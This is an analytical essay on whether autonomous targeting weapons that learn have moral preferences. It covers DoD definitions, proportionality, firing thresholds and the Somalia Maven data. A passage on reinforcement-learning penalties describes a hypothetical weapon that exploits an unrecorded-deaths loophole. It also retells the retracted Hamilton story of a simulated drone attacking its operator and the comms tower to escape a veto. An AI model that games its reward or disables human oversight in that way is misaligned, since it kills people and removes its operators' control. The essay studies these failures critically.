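# Do weapons that learn to select targets have moral preferences? Machine targeting and limits on civilian deaths

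## What does it mean to ask whether a weapon has moral preferences?

An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Armed forces already use a limited number of these weapons, mainly to protect ships, vehicles and buildings against incoming missiles and shells. Newer designs add software that learns from examples to find targets better. In *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian body with a mandate to uphold the law of war, asked whether the public conscience can allow states to hand over life-and-death decisions to machines. One reply is that a targeting weapon makes no such decision, because it gets better at finding what people told it to find but never weighs what a life is worth.

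Suppose a commander sends an autonomous weapon into a valley to destroy enemy tanks, and it finds what looks like a tank beside a house with people inside. Is the object a tank? How many people would a strike kill? Is that too many?

Mistaking a tractor for a tank is a factual error. So is wrongly predicting how many civilians an attack will kill, and the actual death toll will usually reveal that error. Whether that number of deaths is too many is a different kind of question, because two officers can agree on every fact (the tank, the blast radius, a family of four indoors) and still disagree about whether to attack. Counting the dead afterwards will not show which of them was right.

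### What makes a weapon autonomous

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator." Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2012 edition said "human operator" and that the new one drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the change makes little difference. The definition also includes weapons that an operator can override, provided they can select and attack targets without waiting for the operator.

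The Department distinguishes this from a semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The weapon in the valley is therefore semi-autonomous if the commander selected a particular formation of tanks. If she told it to attack any tank of a certain model, it is autonomous, because under the Directive a model of tank is too general to be a specific target group. With an autonomous weapon, people choose a class of targets and the weapon selects the individual targets within it.

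The line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is not always clear. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a drone swarm that a brigade launches at a particular tank formation, which scatters before the swarm arrives. The Directive does not settle whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. The category also depends on how a weapon is used. A drone able to carry out a whole attack alone is in practice semi-autonomous if its users insist on approving each target. The Directive's wording may soon change. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, as the Washington think tank CSIS reports in *Defining Autonomy*, though no reissued text appears to be public yet.

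The US definition doesn't require a weapon to learn, or even to be especially clever. Writers often distinguish automated from autonomous systems, but the political philosopher Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, concedes that the literature is far from clear about where the line falls. Both kinds can run without an operator. His rule of thumb is that an autonomous system responds more flexibly to its surroundings and has more leeway in how it carries out its orders, which also makes it harder to predict. It may also learn from experience, but it doesn't have to.

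Whether a system learns is a separate matter. A fixed system keeps the settings its makers gave it, while a learning system adjusts its settings from examples, either in training before use or, in principle, in the field. The Israeli Harpy drone could detect, attack and destroy enemy radar emitters from the early 1990s. Just Security counts it as arguably autonomous under the US definition, though homing in on a radar signal requires no learning. By contrast, the V2U, a Russian loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target to crash into), reportedly uses AI to perceive, select and attack targets without an operator.

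Learning does not have to widen what a weapon may attack. In Leveringhaus's example, which is close to the case in the valley, a weapon's programming restricts it to attacking enemy tanks, even if it is hard to foresee which tank it will strike, where or when.

### How many deaths are too many?

In the law of war, the rule of proportionality limits the harm that an attack on a tank may do to the house beside it. Articles 51(5)(b) and 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, prohibit attacks in which the expected incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated." Lawyers call this incidental harm collateral damage. The philosopher Zając (2023) treats the treaty's wording as practically identical to the customary rule that the International Committee of the Red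 Cross lists as Rule 14. The statute of the International Criminal Court is more permissive, since it makes an attack a crime only when the harm would be "clearly" excessive.

The words "expected" and "anticipated" tie the rule to what the commander could foresee before launching. If she had good grounds to think the house was empty, but a family had returned an hour before the strike, she has not broken the rule merely because they died. The rule is needed only when civilians are close enough to be at risk and precautions fail to remove that risk. If the weapon can wait until the tank drives away from the house, nobody has to decide how many civilian deaths destroying it would justify.

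When somebody does have to decide, Zając follows earlier writers in splitting the judgement into three parts.

One part is an estimate of civilian harm, which includes whether a house will collapse if a warhead goes off at a given distance, and who is inside. Zając calls the work that software already does here "physics, not ethics", and he reports that even authors sceptical of autonomous weapons accept that machines could do it in its basic form. If a strike also knocks out a power station, and some people die days later because they could not call an ambulance, Zając thinks the estimate must include those deaths, though some lawyers might disagree. Someone has to decide what to count, which is not a question of physics, but once that is decided, the estimate is a forecast.

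Another part is the military advantage, which the tank question above left out. Whether a strike would cause too many deaths depends on what it would achieve, and the value of destroying a tank depends heavily on the commander's plan. In Zając's illustration, a single tank may hardly matter unless it is blocking the road that a major offensive is about to use, and it would hardly matter if the commander had picked another route. Judging the advantage therefore takes both a forecast of what destroying the tank will change and a view of how much that change matters to the commander's aims. The result is rarely a number. Zając would hold the commander's opinion to the standard of a reasonable commander, who does not attach great importance to a useless hill.

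The last step is to judge whether the harm is excessive relative to the advantage. This is an evaluative judgement, meaning a judgement of how good, bad or important something is, rather than a forecast of what will happen. Better data would not settle it, because deaths and military gains have no common unit. Zając asks whether it is acceptable to kill three enemy soldiers if doing so also kills two civilians, when everyone knows the numbers for certain and nothing else is at stake. He answers that it still depends on the circumstances. It is perhaps acceptable in fierce urban fighting, but much less so in most other situations. He doubts that exact answers exist, because we would think someone slightly mad for saying that making seven families homeless to save one life was fine but making eight homeless was not.

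Zając gives a good argument that the three parts can be separated. Lawyers and ethicists regularly judge whether harm is excessive in real and invented cases, though presumably few of them could work out what a bomb does to a wall. If the evaluative judgement required forecasting skill, most of the literature on proportionality would be worthless. The reverse also seems to hold, since an engineer can predict a collapse to the metre and have no view on whether it is worth causing.

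The question "Is this a tank?" belongs to a different rule, the duty to distinguish military targets from civilians, so it is not one of the three parts. It comes up even in an empty desert, where there are no civilians to harm.

### Preferences, thresholds and limits

The word "preference" has a thin sense and a richer one. In the thin sense, a preference is a stable pattern of choosing one outcome over another, whatever produces the pattern. A chess program prefers checkmate to stalemate in this sense. Weapons can obviously have thin preferences too. A weapon that reliably attacks tanks and passes over trucks prefers attacking tanks, and one that reliably holds its fire when the estimate of deaths is high prefers holding fire in those cases.

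A moral preference is one that its holder has because of the moral value of the outcomes and could revise for moral reasons. Suppose an officer refuses to risk more than two civilian lives to destroy a tank. Zając notes that commanders tend to value their own troops above civilians, particularly enemy civilians. The officer comes to see this in herself, decides that it is unfair, and lowers her limit to one. She has changed her mind about how much certain people count, though the facts about tanks and houses are the same. To ask whether a weapon has moral preferences is to ask whether anything in it could hold or change a limit for that kind of reason, rather than because a technician entered a new one.

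Firing thresholds and casualty limits can both stop an attack and are easy to confuse, but only casualty limits concern civilian lives. A firing threshold is the minimum confidence a system must have that an object is a target before it may attack. A casualty limit is the number of expected civilian deaths above which an attack is forbidden or needs higher approval (US forces called theirs the non-combatant casualty cut-off value).

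A stricter firing threshold protects people whom the weapon might mistake for a target, but not people who live next to a real one. Suppose the software identifies the object beside a house as a tank with 97% confidence, and the firing threshold is 90%. The object passes, but the attack stops because the estimated death toll is four and the casualty limit is two. If the casualty limit is removed and the firing threshold is raised to 99%, the attack still stops, but only because 97% is below the new threshold. If a clearer view then raises the software's confidence to 99.5%, the weapon fires with four people still in the house.

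Choosing a firing threshold still involves values, because a lower one means more mistaken attacks in return for fewer missed tanks. The Department of Defense is fairly open about this. Its Directive explains that minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not avoiding all risk by never attacking, but people decide which levels are acceptable.

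### The argument

The numbered steps below combine points from across the literature into a case against attributing moral preferences to these weapons. Leveringhaus and Zając make most of these points but do not state the argument in this form.

1. People fix, before use, the categories of thing that the weapon may attack.
2. Learning improves the weapon's performance within those categories: it finds and hits the permitted targets more reliably.
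3. Performance is not valuation. Getting better at finding and hitting targets does not involve judging how many civilian deaths are acceptable or what a life is worth.
4. So the weapon has no moral preferences.

The claim about learning is about engineering, while the claim about categories is about how people design and govern weapons. US policy partly supports the claim about categories. Under the Directive, senior officials must review an approved weapon again if its algorithms or intended targets change enough to fall outside the original approval.

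The argument allows the weapon to make choices, as long as none of them is a judgement about the worth of the people nearby. Leveringhaus distinguishes the programmer's macro-choice to attack a certain category of target from the machine's micro-choice of one member of that category over another. A learning weapon in the valley makes many micro-choices, such as which tank to attack first and whether to attack now or in ten minutes.

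The claim that performance is not valuation is conceptual, and the philosophical argument depends mostly on it. Some engineers have proposed training weapons on examples of human proportionality judgements. Zając, following an earlier writer, makes a version of this claim in a footnote, replying that such a weapon "would merely be imitating moral reasoning" and not doing any. The last step in the list also relies on the unstated assumption that a weapon of this kind has no source of moral preferences other than its fixed categories and what it learns within them.

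The modest version of the conclusion is that these weapons, which learn to find targets within categories set by people, have no moral preferences. The strong version is that no machine could have them. The premises describe only one kind of design, so they do not show whether a machine built differently could have moral preferences.

Zając does not go as far as the strong conclusion. He holds that no software "below the level of human intelligence" and general understanding of the world can make judgements of excess, which leaves open whether software that reaches that level could. Leveringhaus comes closer to the strong conclusion when he writes that it is hard to see how a machine could ever make the qualitative judgement of who is a combatant, but that judgement concerns who may be attacked, not how much a life is worth.

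The strong conclusion requires a further premise, that valuing a life takes something no machine can have. Leveringhaus reports the critics' suggestion that an artillery operator has a life of his own to lose and appreciates its value, while a machine does not. If moral preference requires having such a life and appreciating it, no training on tanks will supply that, and perhaps no other training will either. Somebody who rejects the premise can still accept everything in the numbered argument. If an engineer one day built a machine that did weigh lives, the strong conclusion would be false, but that would not give the weapon in the valley moral preferences.

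## What does a weapon learn when it learns to select targets better?

Software that finds targets usually learns through supervised learning. The Australian Army Research Centre describes this as training on labelled pairs of inputs and outputs to make the prediction error as small as possible. For the weapon in the valley, each input is an image and each output is a label, either "tank" or "not a tank".

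### How training works

People first collect thousands of images and label each one. The software starts with settings that are close to random and turns each image into a number between 0 and 1. An error measure compares that number with the label. If people labelled the image as a tank, a score of 0.3 is a large error and 0.95 is a small one. The training procedure then shifts the settings slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error and moves on to the next image. After enough repetitions, the software gives high scores to things that look like the labelled tanks, including tanks in new images.

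The confidence score is the estimated probability that an object is a tank. Deciding whether to attack also requires a firing threshold, which somebody has to choose.

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, describes how a team in Ukraine's defence ministry trained software to find Russian equipment in drone footage. Volunteers and companies did much of the labelling, so the team wrote common rules for them. It also kept a separate set of images for testing, because software can score well on its training images by memorising them. For a given tank, the test set includes pictures of it in other colours, in camouflage, in a bush and under an anti-drone net.

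### Where people's values come in

People's judgements enter the training through the labels, although nothing in the procedure specifies what a life is worth. Somebody has to decide whether a civilian lorry carrying ammunition counts as a target. Labelling people is much harder. Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises new weapons, pointed out in a 2019 policy note that sensors detect stand-ins for a person's status, such as outlines and gestures. Whether a person holding a firearm may lawfully be attacked depends on a judgement about the circumstances, so detecting the firearm would not be enough. If labellers mark every man with a rifle as a target, the software will get very good at finding men with rifles. Training can't reveal that the labels were wrong, because the error measure compares the software's scores with the labels, not with the law.

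People also decide how bad it is for a weapon to attack something that isn't a target, and how bad it is to miss something that is. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, noted that standard learning methods are designed to maximize accuracy, which in effect sets the probability threshold at 0.5. A designer who keeps that default is treating the destruction of a tractor as no worse than the escape of a tank, perhaps without noticing.

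If the designer does put a cost on each error, the right threshold follows. Let p be the probability that the object is a target, c1 the cost of a wrongful attack and c2 the cost of a missed target, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. An attack is wrongful with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c1. Holding fire misses a target with probability p, so its expected cost is p × c2. Attacking is the cheaper choice only if

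(1 − p) × c1 < p × c2

Adding p × c1 to both sides gives c1 < p × (c1 + c2), and therefore

**p > c1 / (c1 + c2)**

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the threshold in this form and credits the reasoning to Elkan. If a wrongful attack is nine times as bad as a missed tank, the threshold is 0.9, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 0.99.

A weapon that follows this rule will sometimes not fire at an object that is probably a tank. With a threshold of 0.9, it does not fire at an object that is 80% likely to be one. Elkan's example is a bank that sensibly refuses a large card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate.

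The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so multiplying both by ten leaves it unchanged. It shows how bad the designers consider a wrongful attack compared with a missed tank, but not the absolute value they place on a life. With a single ratio, hitting an empty tractor also counts the same as hitting a full school bus. Designers could use a different threshold for each object, as a bank might for payments of different sizes, but they would still have to supply the costs.

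In Elkan's framework, learning estimates the probabilities and people specify the costs separately, so better training improves p without changing the cost ratio. In practice, people can also put the cost ratio into the training data. Elkan proved that if a method normally uses a threshold of 0.5, designers can in principle make it behave as if the threshold were 0.9 by giving it nine times as many examples of things that aren't tanks. People still chose the ratio, but it is much harder to notice in the training data than in a settings file. For the learning methods he examined, Elkan advised against this and recommended estimating probabilities first and applying the costs afterwards. According to *Classifier Calibration* (2021), keeping the two separate lets people easily adjust the decision rule when the costs change, provided the probabilities are accurate.

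### A hundred tanks among a thousand objects

Suppose the valley contains 1,000 objects, of which 100 are tanks, and the weapon attacks everything it flags. Before further training, it finds 60% of the tanks and wrongly flags 2% of the other 900 objects. Afterwards, it finds 90% of the tanks and wrongly flags 1% of the other objects. The people in charge still consider a wrongful attack nine times as bad as a missed tank, so the threshold stays at 0.9. In the last column, each missed tank counts as 1 and each wrongful attack as 9.

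| | Tanks hit | Tanks missed | Wrongful attacks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 40 | 18 | 202 |
| After training | 90 | 10 | 9 | 91 |
| Weapon never fires | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Wrongful attacks fall by half, so civilians the weapon might mistake for targets are safer. The improvement comes entirely from better estimates of which objects are tanks. The labels, the cost ratio and the threshold are the same as before, so nobody has changed how they value any outcome.

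By its owners' standard, the weapon was worse than useless before training, since never firing would have brought a penalty of 100 instead of 202. The trained weapon is only slightly better than no weapon. If its owners thought a wrongful attack was 99 times as bad as a missed tank, the trained weapon's nine mistakes and ten misses would bring a penalty of 901. They would then do better to keep it switched off, or to raise the threshold to 0.99 and see how many tanks it still found. The software performs the same in both cases, and whether it performs well enough depends on the ratio its owners set.

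The confidence scores were also too high before training. Every object the weapon attacked had a score above 0.9, but only 60 of the 78 (77%) were tanks. The formula assumes that the scores are calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten of the objects scored at 0.9 are tanks. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) points out that, in general, the threshold the formula gives is no longer the best one without calibration. After training, 90 of the 99 objects attacked (91%) were tanks, which is consistent with a threshold of 0.9.

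Scores can also become misleading when the surroundings change. Suppose engineers trained the software on images of which half showed tanks, and then sent it to a valley where one object in ten is a tank. Elkan's paper includes a method for correcting the scores. If tanks and other objects each look the same as they did in training, an uncorrected score of 0.9 means only a 50% chance of a tank in the valley. Relying on uncorrected scores would lead to many wrongful attacks because of a mistake about how common tanks are, without any change in anyone's view of civilians.

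The safety gain in the table is per thousand objects. If the commander trusts the improved weapon enough to send it into three such valleys instead of one, wrongful attacks rise from 18 to 27. Leveringhaus mentions a similar hypothesis about precision weapons, that armed forces trust the weapons' accuracy and so use them where accidents are bound to happen.

### When the category drifts

The argument against moral preferences began with the claim that people fix a weapon's target categories before use. People do fix the words in the orders, such as "enemy tanks", but the weapon's effective category is the set of things it will actually attack. That set depends on the examples the weapon learned from and never matches the words exactly. In the valley, the effective category after training leaves out ten tanks and includes nine things that aren't tanks.

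If engineers train the software before deployment and then freeze its settings, the same image will always get the same score, but the battlefield can change. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* reports a scenario that lawyers and technical experts discussed at a symposium in May 2025. An enemy puts tyres on its tanks, and the sensors no longer recognise them. The effective target category then excludes these tanks, even though the orders still cover them. The Australian Army Research Centre sees this as a general problem, since supervised learning depends on training data that represent the conditions of use, and in defence they rarely do.

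Some software can keep adjusting its settings while it operates. Leveringhaus worries that if a child throws a rock at a robot patrolling during a military occupation, the robot's software could "learn" that children in general are threats and that it should target them. He says nobody can rule this out, but he doesn't claim it has happened.

Ordinary training could lead a robot to target children. Suppose the robot automatically labels anything that strikes it as a threat, and a child strikes it. The child becomes a labelled example, and the software adjusts its settings so that similar objects get higher threat scores. If the child differs from the other examples in memory mainly by being small and running, the scores of small running figures rise. Few later examples may correct this, because children who do nothing don't trigger a label. Eventually, a girl running home from school could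 score above the threshold for selection as a target.

That would be a terrible result, but the robot's software would only have raised its estimate of how likely a child is to attack. Unlike the officer who lowered her casualty limit out of fairness, the software would have had no view, before or after the change, about how much a child's life counts. Engineers would repair it by adding thousands of examples of harmless children and retraining it.

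Still, the case seriously weakens the claim that a weapon's categories are fixed. People chose the word "threat", but the robot's experience determined what counted as one. A category such as "tank" is less likely to shift in this way, partly because a weapon that hunts tanks gets little feedback. After a strike, nobody tells it whether it hit a tank or a tractor, and if it treats its own guesses as correct labels, it may just become more confident in its mistakes. The ICRC has a related concern that machine learning in targeting makes weapons inherently unpredictable. A learning weapon's effective category can therefore change without anyone deciding to change it. This doesn't give the weapon moral preferences, since the change follows patterns in the data and not a judgement about anyone's worth. But people can't infer from a weapon's lack of moral views that it will attack only tanks.

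### Penalties for civilian harm

In supervised learning, the software never learns from what its attacks do, whereas in reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, usually in a simulation, and receives points for the results. Training then makes the actions that led to higher totals more likely. Designers could deduct points for harming civilians, and a weapon trained this way might learn to wait until the tank drives away from the house.

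That training teaches the weapon more than how to estimate p, because it also shapes how the weapon trades tanks against civilian deaths. The weapon would have learned a preference for sparing civilians, in the thin sense of the word. The designers still set the trade-off by choosing how many points each is worth. Whether a programmed penalty can count as the machine's own value is a separate question.

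The penalty also has to depend on something that the simulation or the sensors can measure, so it can fail when they miss deaths. Suppose a weapon gains 10 points for destroying a tank, loses 1 for every minute it waits, and loses 5 for every dead civilian its camera records. Four civilians are in the house next to the tank. If the weapon fires at once in clear view, all four die on camera and it scores 10 − 20 = −10. If it waits eight minutes for the tank to move off before firing, it scores 10 − 8 = 2 and nobody in the house dies. If it fires at once through thick smoke, all four die, but the camera records none of the deaths and the weapon scores 10.

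Training will favour firing through smoke, because the system loses no points for civilian deaths that aren't recorded. In this case it has lost none, although four people are dead. The designers meant to penalise deaths but wrote a penalty for recorded deaths, and the training procedure used only the written penalty. The weapon isn't hiding the bodies and hasn't decided that the deaths don't matter. The designers could fix this case by counting everyone inside the blast radius, seen or unseen, but that count might still leave out people who die later of their injuries, which someone would also have to anticipate.

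The best-known illustration of a badly specified penalty is hypothetical, though many people first heard it as fact. At a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described what sounded like a simulated test. In PolitiFact's account, a drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human operator giving the final go-ahead. Training had reinforced destroying the missiles, so when the operator said no, the drone attacked the operator. According to IoT World Today's *AI Drone May ‘Kill’ Its Human Operator to Accomplish Mission*, the next version lost points for killing the operator, so it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to stop it.

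The society added a notice to its website on 2 June saying that Hamilton had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* quotes his clarification: "We've never run that experiment."

So the story is no evidence about what any drone has done, but it does show how a penalty can fail to serve its purpose. In the first version, the drone loses points when the operator vetoes a strike and loses none for killing the operator. The new penalty deducts points for killing the operator but leaves the loss from a veto unchanged, so cutting the link becomes the way to avoid a veto that loses the fewest points. A designer might instead award points for obeying a veto, but if obeying earned as many points as destroying a missile site, the drone could gain by proposing absurd targets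 for the operator to refuse.

The story also requires a drone that can attack its operator in the simulation, and training that runs long enough for the drone to discover by chance that doing so increases its reward. Software that only scores images for the presence of tanks can't learn to do this, because it has no actions to try and its training never rewards it for a destroyed target.

### Do fielded weapons learn in use?

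The worry about the stone-throwing child applies only if a weapon's settings keep changing after deployment. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) says that a growing number of deployed systems already use machine learning, including uncrewed aircraft, surface vessels and submarines. But the detailed public accounts from 2025 and 2026 mostly describe learning that happens between uses.

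The Institute for the Study of War (2025), a Washington research group, described drones in the war in Ukraine that store an image of a target and lock onto it even if it moves. In June 2025, it judged that these drones still needed people to tell targets apart. Storing one image for one flight is closer to memorizing a particular target than to learning to recognize a type of target.

Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, reports experts' claims that Ukraine's Hornet drones can identify and track targets by themselves once launched towards a general area, which may be over 100 miles away. An analyst at Janes, a defence intelligence company, said the system was trained on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment from earlier in the war. On this account, the learning took place before launch. A military analyst quoted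 by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, in *Without GPS and constant communication*, similarly says that drone software generally compares camera images with examples uploaded beforehand.

Learning between uses can still be quick. According to CSIS, Ukrainian firms prefer small models trained on small datasets, partly because they can retrain and update them quickly as conditions change. The clearest example is Zvook, a network of microphones that listens for drones and missiles. It is not a weapon, but its software learns in a similar way. When a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings for training, and then upgrades all the listening stations remotely. According to UNN's *Ukraine and NATO have developed AI models for predicting UAV attacks*, the defence ministry had opened 5 million battlefield images to developers by August 2026.

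US policy makes it difficult for weapons to learn while in use, but doesn't forbid it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that under Directive 3000.09, a system must go through testing and evaluation again if its operating state changes, for example because of machine learning. A weapon that adjusted itself after every strike would presumably need new tests each time, which nobody could carry out in the middle of a mission.

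The evidence suggests that engineers retrain today's targeting software between missions and then send out a new version. It does not rule out a fielded weapon that learns in use, which an army might well keep secret. For weapons retrained between missions, the premise of fixed categories holds reasonably well during a mission, and people can check before the next one whether the effective category has moved.

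Two US Army officers writing for the Lieber Institute think that armies will need to update targeting software in the field, "sometimes in hours, not weeks or months". Under Army rules, a change that substantially alters a weapon's intended use or expected effects cancels its legal approval. The officers want the Army to decide when retraining a weapon on new enemy tactics requires a new legal review. This is hard because retraining can change more than engineers intend. Engineers who add pictures of tyre-covered tanks to the training set want only to make the software recognise those tanks again. But if the software picks up on the tyres more than the tanks, a lorry taking tyres to a garage may now score above the threshold. Unless somebody thinks to test the update on such lorries, the first sign of the error will be a wrongful attack.

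## Who sets limits on civilian deaths, and how have they worked with machine-assisted targeting?

Even if software can reliably tell tanks from lorries, someone must still decide how many people in the house next to a tank may die in a strike on it. The United States and, according to its own officers, Israel have at times decided part of this in advance by giving commanders a numerical threshold for civilian deaths. Whether a strike falls below the threshold depends on a forecast made before the strike.

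### How planners forecast civilian deaths

US planners estimate collateral damage by a standard method, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff set out in a 2009 instruction. They confirm that the object is the intended military target and check whether it or anything nearby is on a list of protected places, such as schools and hospitals. They then draw a circle around the aim point, sized for the weapon so that people outside it are unlikely to be harmed. If there are no civilian buildings inside the circle, the estimate is low and they can stop there. Otherwise, they look for ways to reduce the risk to civilians, such as using a smaller bomb, using a fuse that lets the bomb bury itself before it explodes, or attacking at a different hour. They estimate deaths only if civilians would still be at risk.

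In *Collateral Damage and the Administrative Process of Targeted Killings*, the law professor McNeal contrasts this practice with legal scholarship, which often describes a "binary balancing process" that weighs deaths against military advantage. In his account, commanders use a series of mitigation techniques to reduce the expected harm, and they weigh those techniques against the needs of the mission and the threat to their own troops. Planners have usually changed the attack to reduce the expected deaths before anyone asks whether there would be too many.

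The planners estimate deaths with simple arithmetic, roughly as in this example with invented figures. Suppose the circle covers one house with a floor area of 200 square metres. Their tables list three people per 100 square metres at night and one by day, and the planners expect half of the people inside to die. They would estimate 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 deaths from a night attack and 2 × 1 × 0.5 = 1 from a daytime attack, so they would recommend attacking by day.

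The tables contain averages, so they don't account for unusual gatherings such as a family wedding. The method also leaves out passers-by and the chance that the bomb malfunctions or misses the point where the crew aimed it. A strike can therefore kill thirty people even when a competent estimate put the number at three.

A more systematic gap is that the casualty figure leaves out later deaths. It covers only people whom the blast, fragments or a collapsing building would hit. If a strike on an electricity substation stops the pumps that supply a town with clean water, some people may die of disease over the following weeks. Planners can consider such effects separately, but they don't compare them with the limit. Zając thinks a proper judgement of proportionality has to count these deaths.

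Thorne (2020), a US Air Force officer, argues in *Warriors and War Algorithms*, a paper for the Naval War College, that AI could model weapons effects more accurately and help analysts foresee "previously unknown second-order effects" on civilians. Suppose a strike on the substation is estimated to kill four people and the limit is ten. If a model also predicts 20 deaths from dirty water, the estimate rises to 24 and the strike needs higher approval, even though the limit hasn't changed. The prediction may matter legally too, since a commander can hardly claim she didn't expect deaths that were included in the estimate she was given.

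### What a casualty limit decides

A casualty limit determines who may approve a strike. In the US-led campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, the decision on a strike above the limit could go to the head of the air operations centre, the regional commander or the defense secretary, according to the trade publication Defense Daily.

Suppose the officer responsible for the valley has a limit of five civilian deaths. She can approve a strike on her own if it is estimated to kill four civilians. If the estimate is seven, she must ask a general, who may well approve it.

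The officer has to judge proportionality in every case, because neither number shows whether the strike is lawful. Four civilian deaths are probably excessive if the target is a broken-down army truck, even though they fall below the limit. If the target is a rocket launcher about to fire on a crowded town, seven deaths exceed the limit but may not be excessive. The limit only determines when she may no longer make the judgement alone. People often miss this, and The Cipher Brief, discussing a partly declassified report on US strikes between 2015 and 2017, noted continuing confusion over what the military considered an "acceptable number" of civilians to put at risk.

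A government can also limit the probability of civilian harm rather than the number of deaths. According to *Double Standards* (2021), the Obama administration's guidance for drone strikes outside declared war zones required near certainty that a strike would cause no civilian casualties.

A casualty limit and a rule requiring near certainty that no civilian will be hurt can lead to different decisions. A strike with a 50% chance of killing one farmer has an expected death toll of 0.5, so it passes a casualty limit of one, but it fails the near-certainty rule. A strike with a 2% chance of killing all 50 civilians on a bus has an expected toll of 0.02 × 50 = 1, which is twice as high, yet an officer might reasonably call its 98% chance of hurting no civilians near certainty. More information about the strikes can't settle which rule to use, because the choice depends on a moral judgment about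 whether a small risk of a massacre is worse than a large risk of a single death.

### How the US number moved

The US cut-off value was 30 for the 2003 invasion of Iraq and one in Afghanistan in 2009. *Targeted Killing and Accountability* (McNeal, 2014) gives both figures, and other legal scholars cite it for them. Some writers give 29 for Iraq, probably because that was the highest estimate commanders could approve without asking Washington.

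It is risky to read a casualty limit as the value an army puts on a life. The US limit was thirty times higher in Iraq in 2003 than in Afghanistan in 2009, but the wars were different. In 2003 US forces were trying to bring down a government quickly, while in 2009 they were trying to win over the Afghan population, and their generals had come to believe that civilian deaths were helping the Taliban. The higher limit in Iraq also reflected how little central control the leadership wanted over strikes in the opening phase. Senior people may set a high limit partly to avoid frequent requests for approval.

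The limit also varied with the target. The political scientist Mathias Delori (2020) writes that the limit of 29 in Iraq applied to high-value targets, such as senior officials of Saddam Hussein's government, and fell significantly when the target was an ordinary fighter. In the campaign against Islamic State, according to Defense Daily, the process was supposed to take account of urban density, the value of the target and the surrounding buildings, including homes and mosques. So a family living beside a general had less protection than one living beside a private. One would expect this from the rule of proportionality, since killing a general usually brings a larger military advantage, but somebody had to decide how much less protection the general's neighbors should get.

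The Pentagon removed the cut-off value from its doctrine in 2018. Defense Daily reported three years later that the move had gained little attention, and that officials and campaigners were discussing whether to restore the number or replace it with a non-numerical measure. The Pentagon's reasons are harder to establish. There are familiar objections to such a number, but they are not an official explanation. Commanders may come to treat a limit of ten as permission to kill ten. An enemy could also use a published number to work out how many civilians to keep around a headquarters. Without the number, however, commanders still have to decide which strikes to approve, and outsiders lose one of the few figures they could use to compare one war with another.

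The people who set such rules can also change how compliance is checked. In 2025 Ismay and Khan reported in the *New York Times* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was moving to close the Pentagon's office for civilian harm policy and the centre that handled training and procedures. Officials also expected cuts to the staff in regional commands who assess the risk to civilians from airstrikes.

### Somalia: looser rules and new software

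In Somalia, US leaders loosened the rules on civilian harm in the same year that the military introduced targeting software. The software came from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that trained computer vision on drone footage and other imagery to detect people, vehicles and other objects. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after staff protests, and the software company Palantir took over. Maven points out possible targets and people decide whether to attack them, so it is not an autonomous weapon.

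*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the casualty monitor Airwars, reports that Maven reached a US special forces base in Somalia in December 2017, a date taken from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Airwars compared its records of strikes attributed to US forces in the two years before that month with those from the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the results as they appeared in The Intercept's version of the analysis. The deaths per strike in the table are calculated from those results.

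| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the rise in strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The extra strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 came from an increase in deaths per strike.

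The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is fairly weak. The observed rate rose from one in seven of 64 strikes (about nine) to one in five of 153 (about 31). If the risk had stayed the same, a gap this large would still appear by chance in roughly one comparison out of four.

Looser rules could also explain the rise in strikes. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which relaxed the near-certainty standard there. Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, adds that the 2017 changes moved approval away from the White House and let lower levels of command authorise strikes. Either change could have increased strikes and deaths without any software.

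The timing suggests that the new rules mattered. US Africa Command counted 35 strikes in Somalia in 2017 and 47 in 2018, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019). Amnesty International said at the time that strikes had tripled since 2016, which implies about 16 that year. So the official count roughly doubled in 2017, and Maven was not there for the first eleven months of that year.

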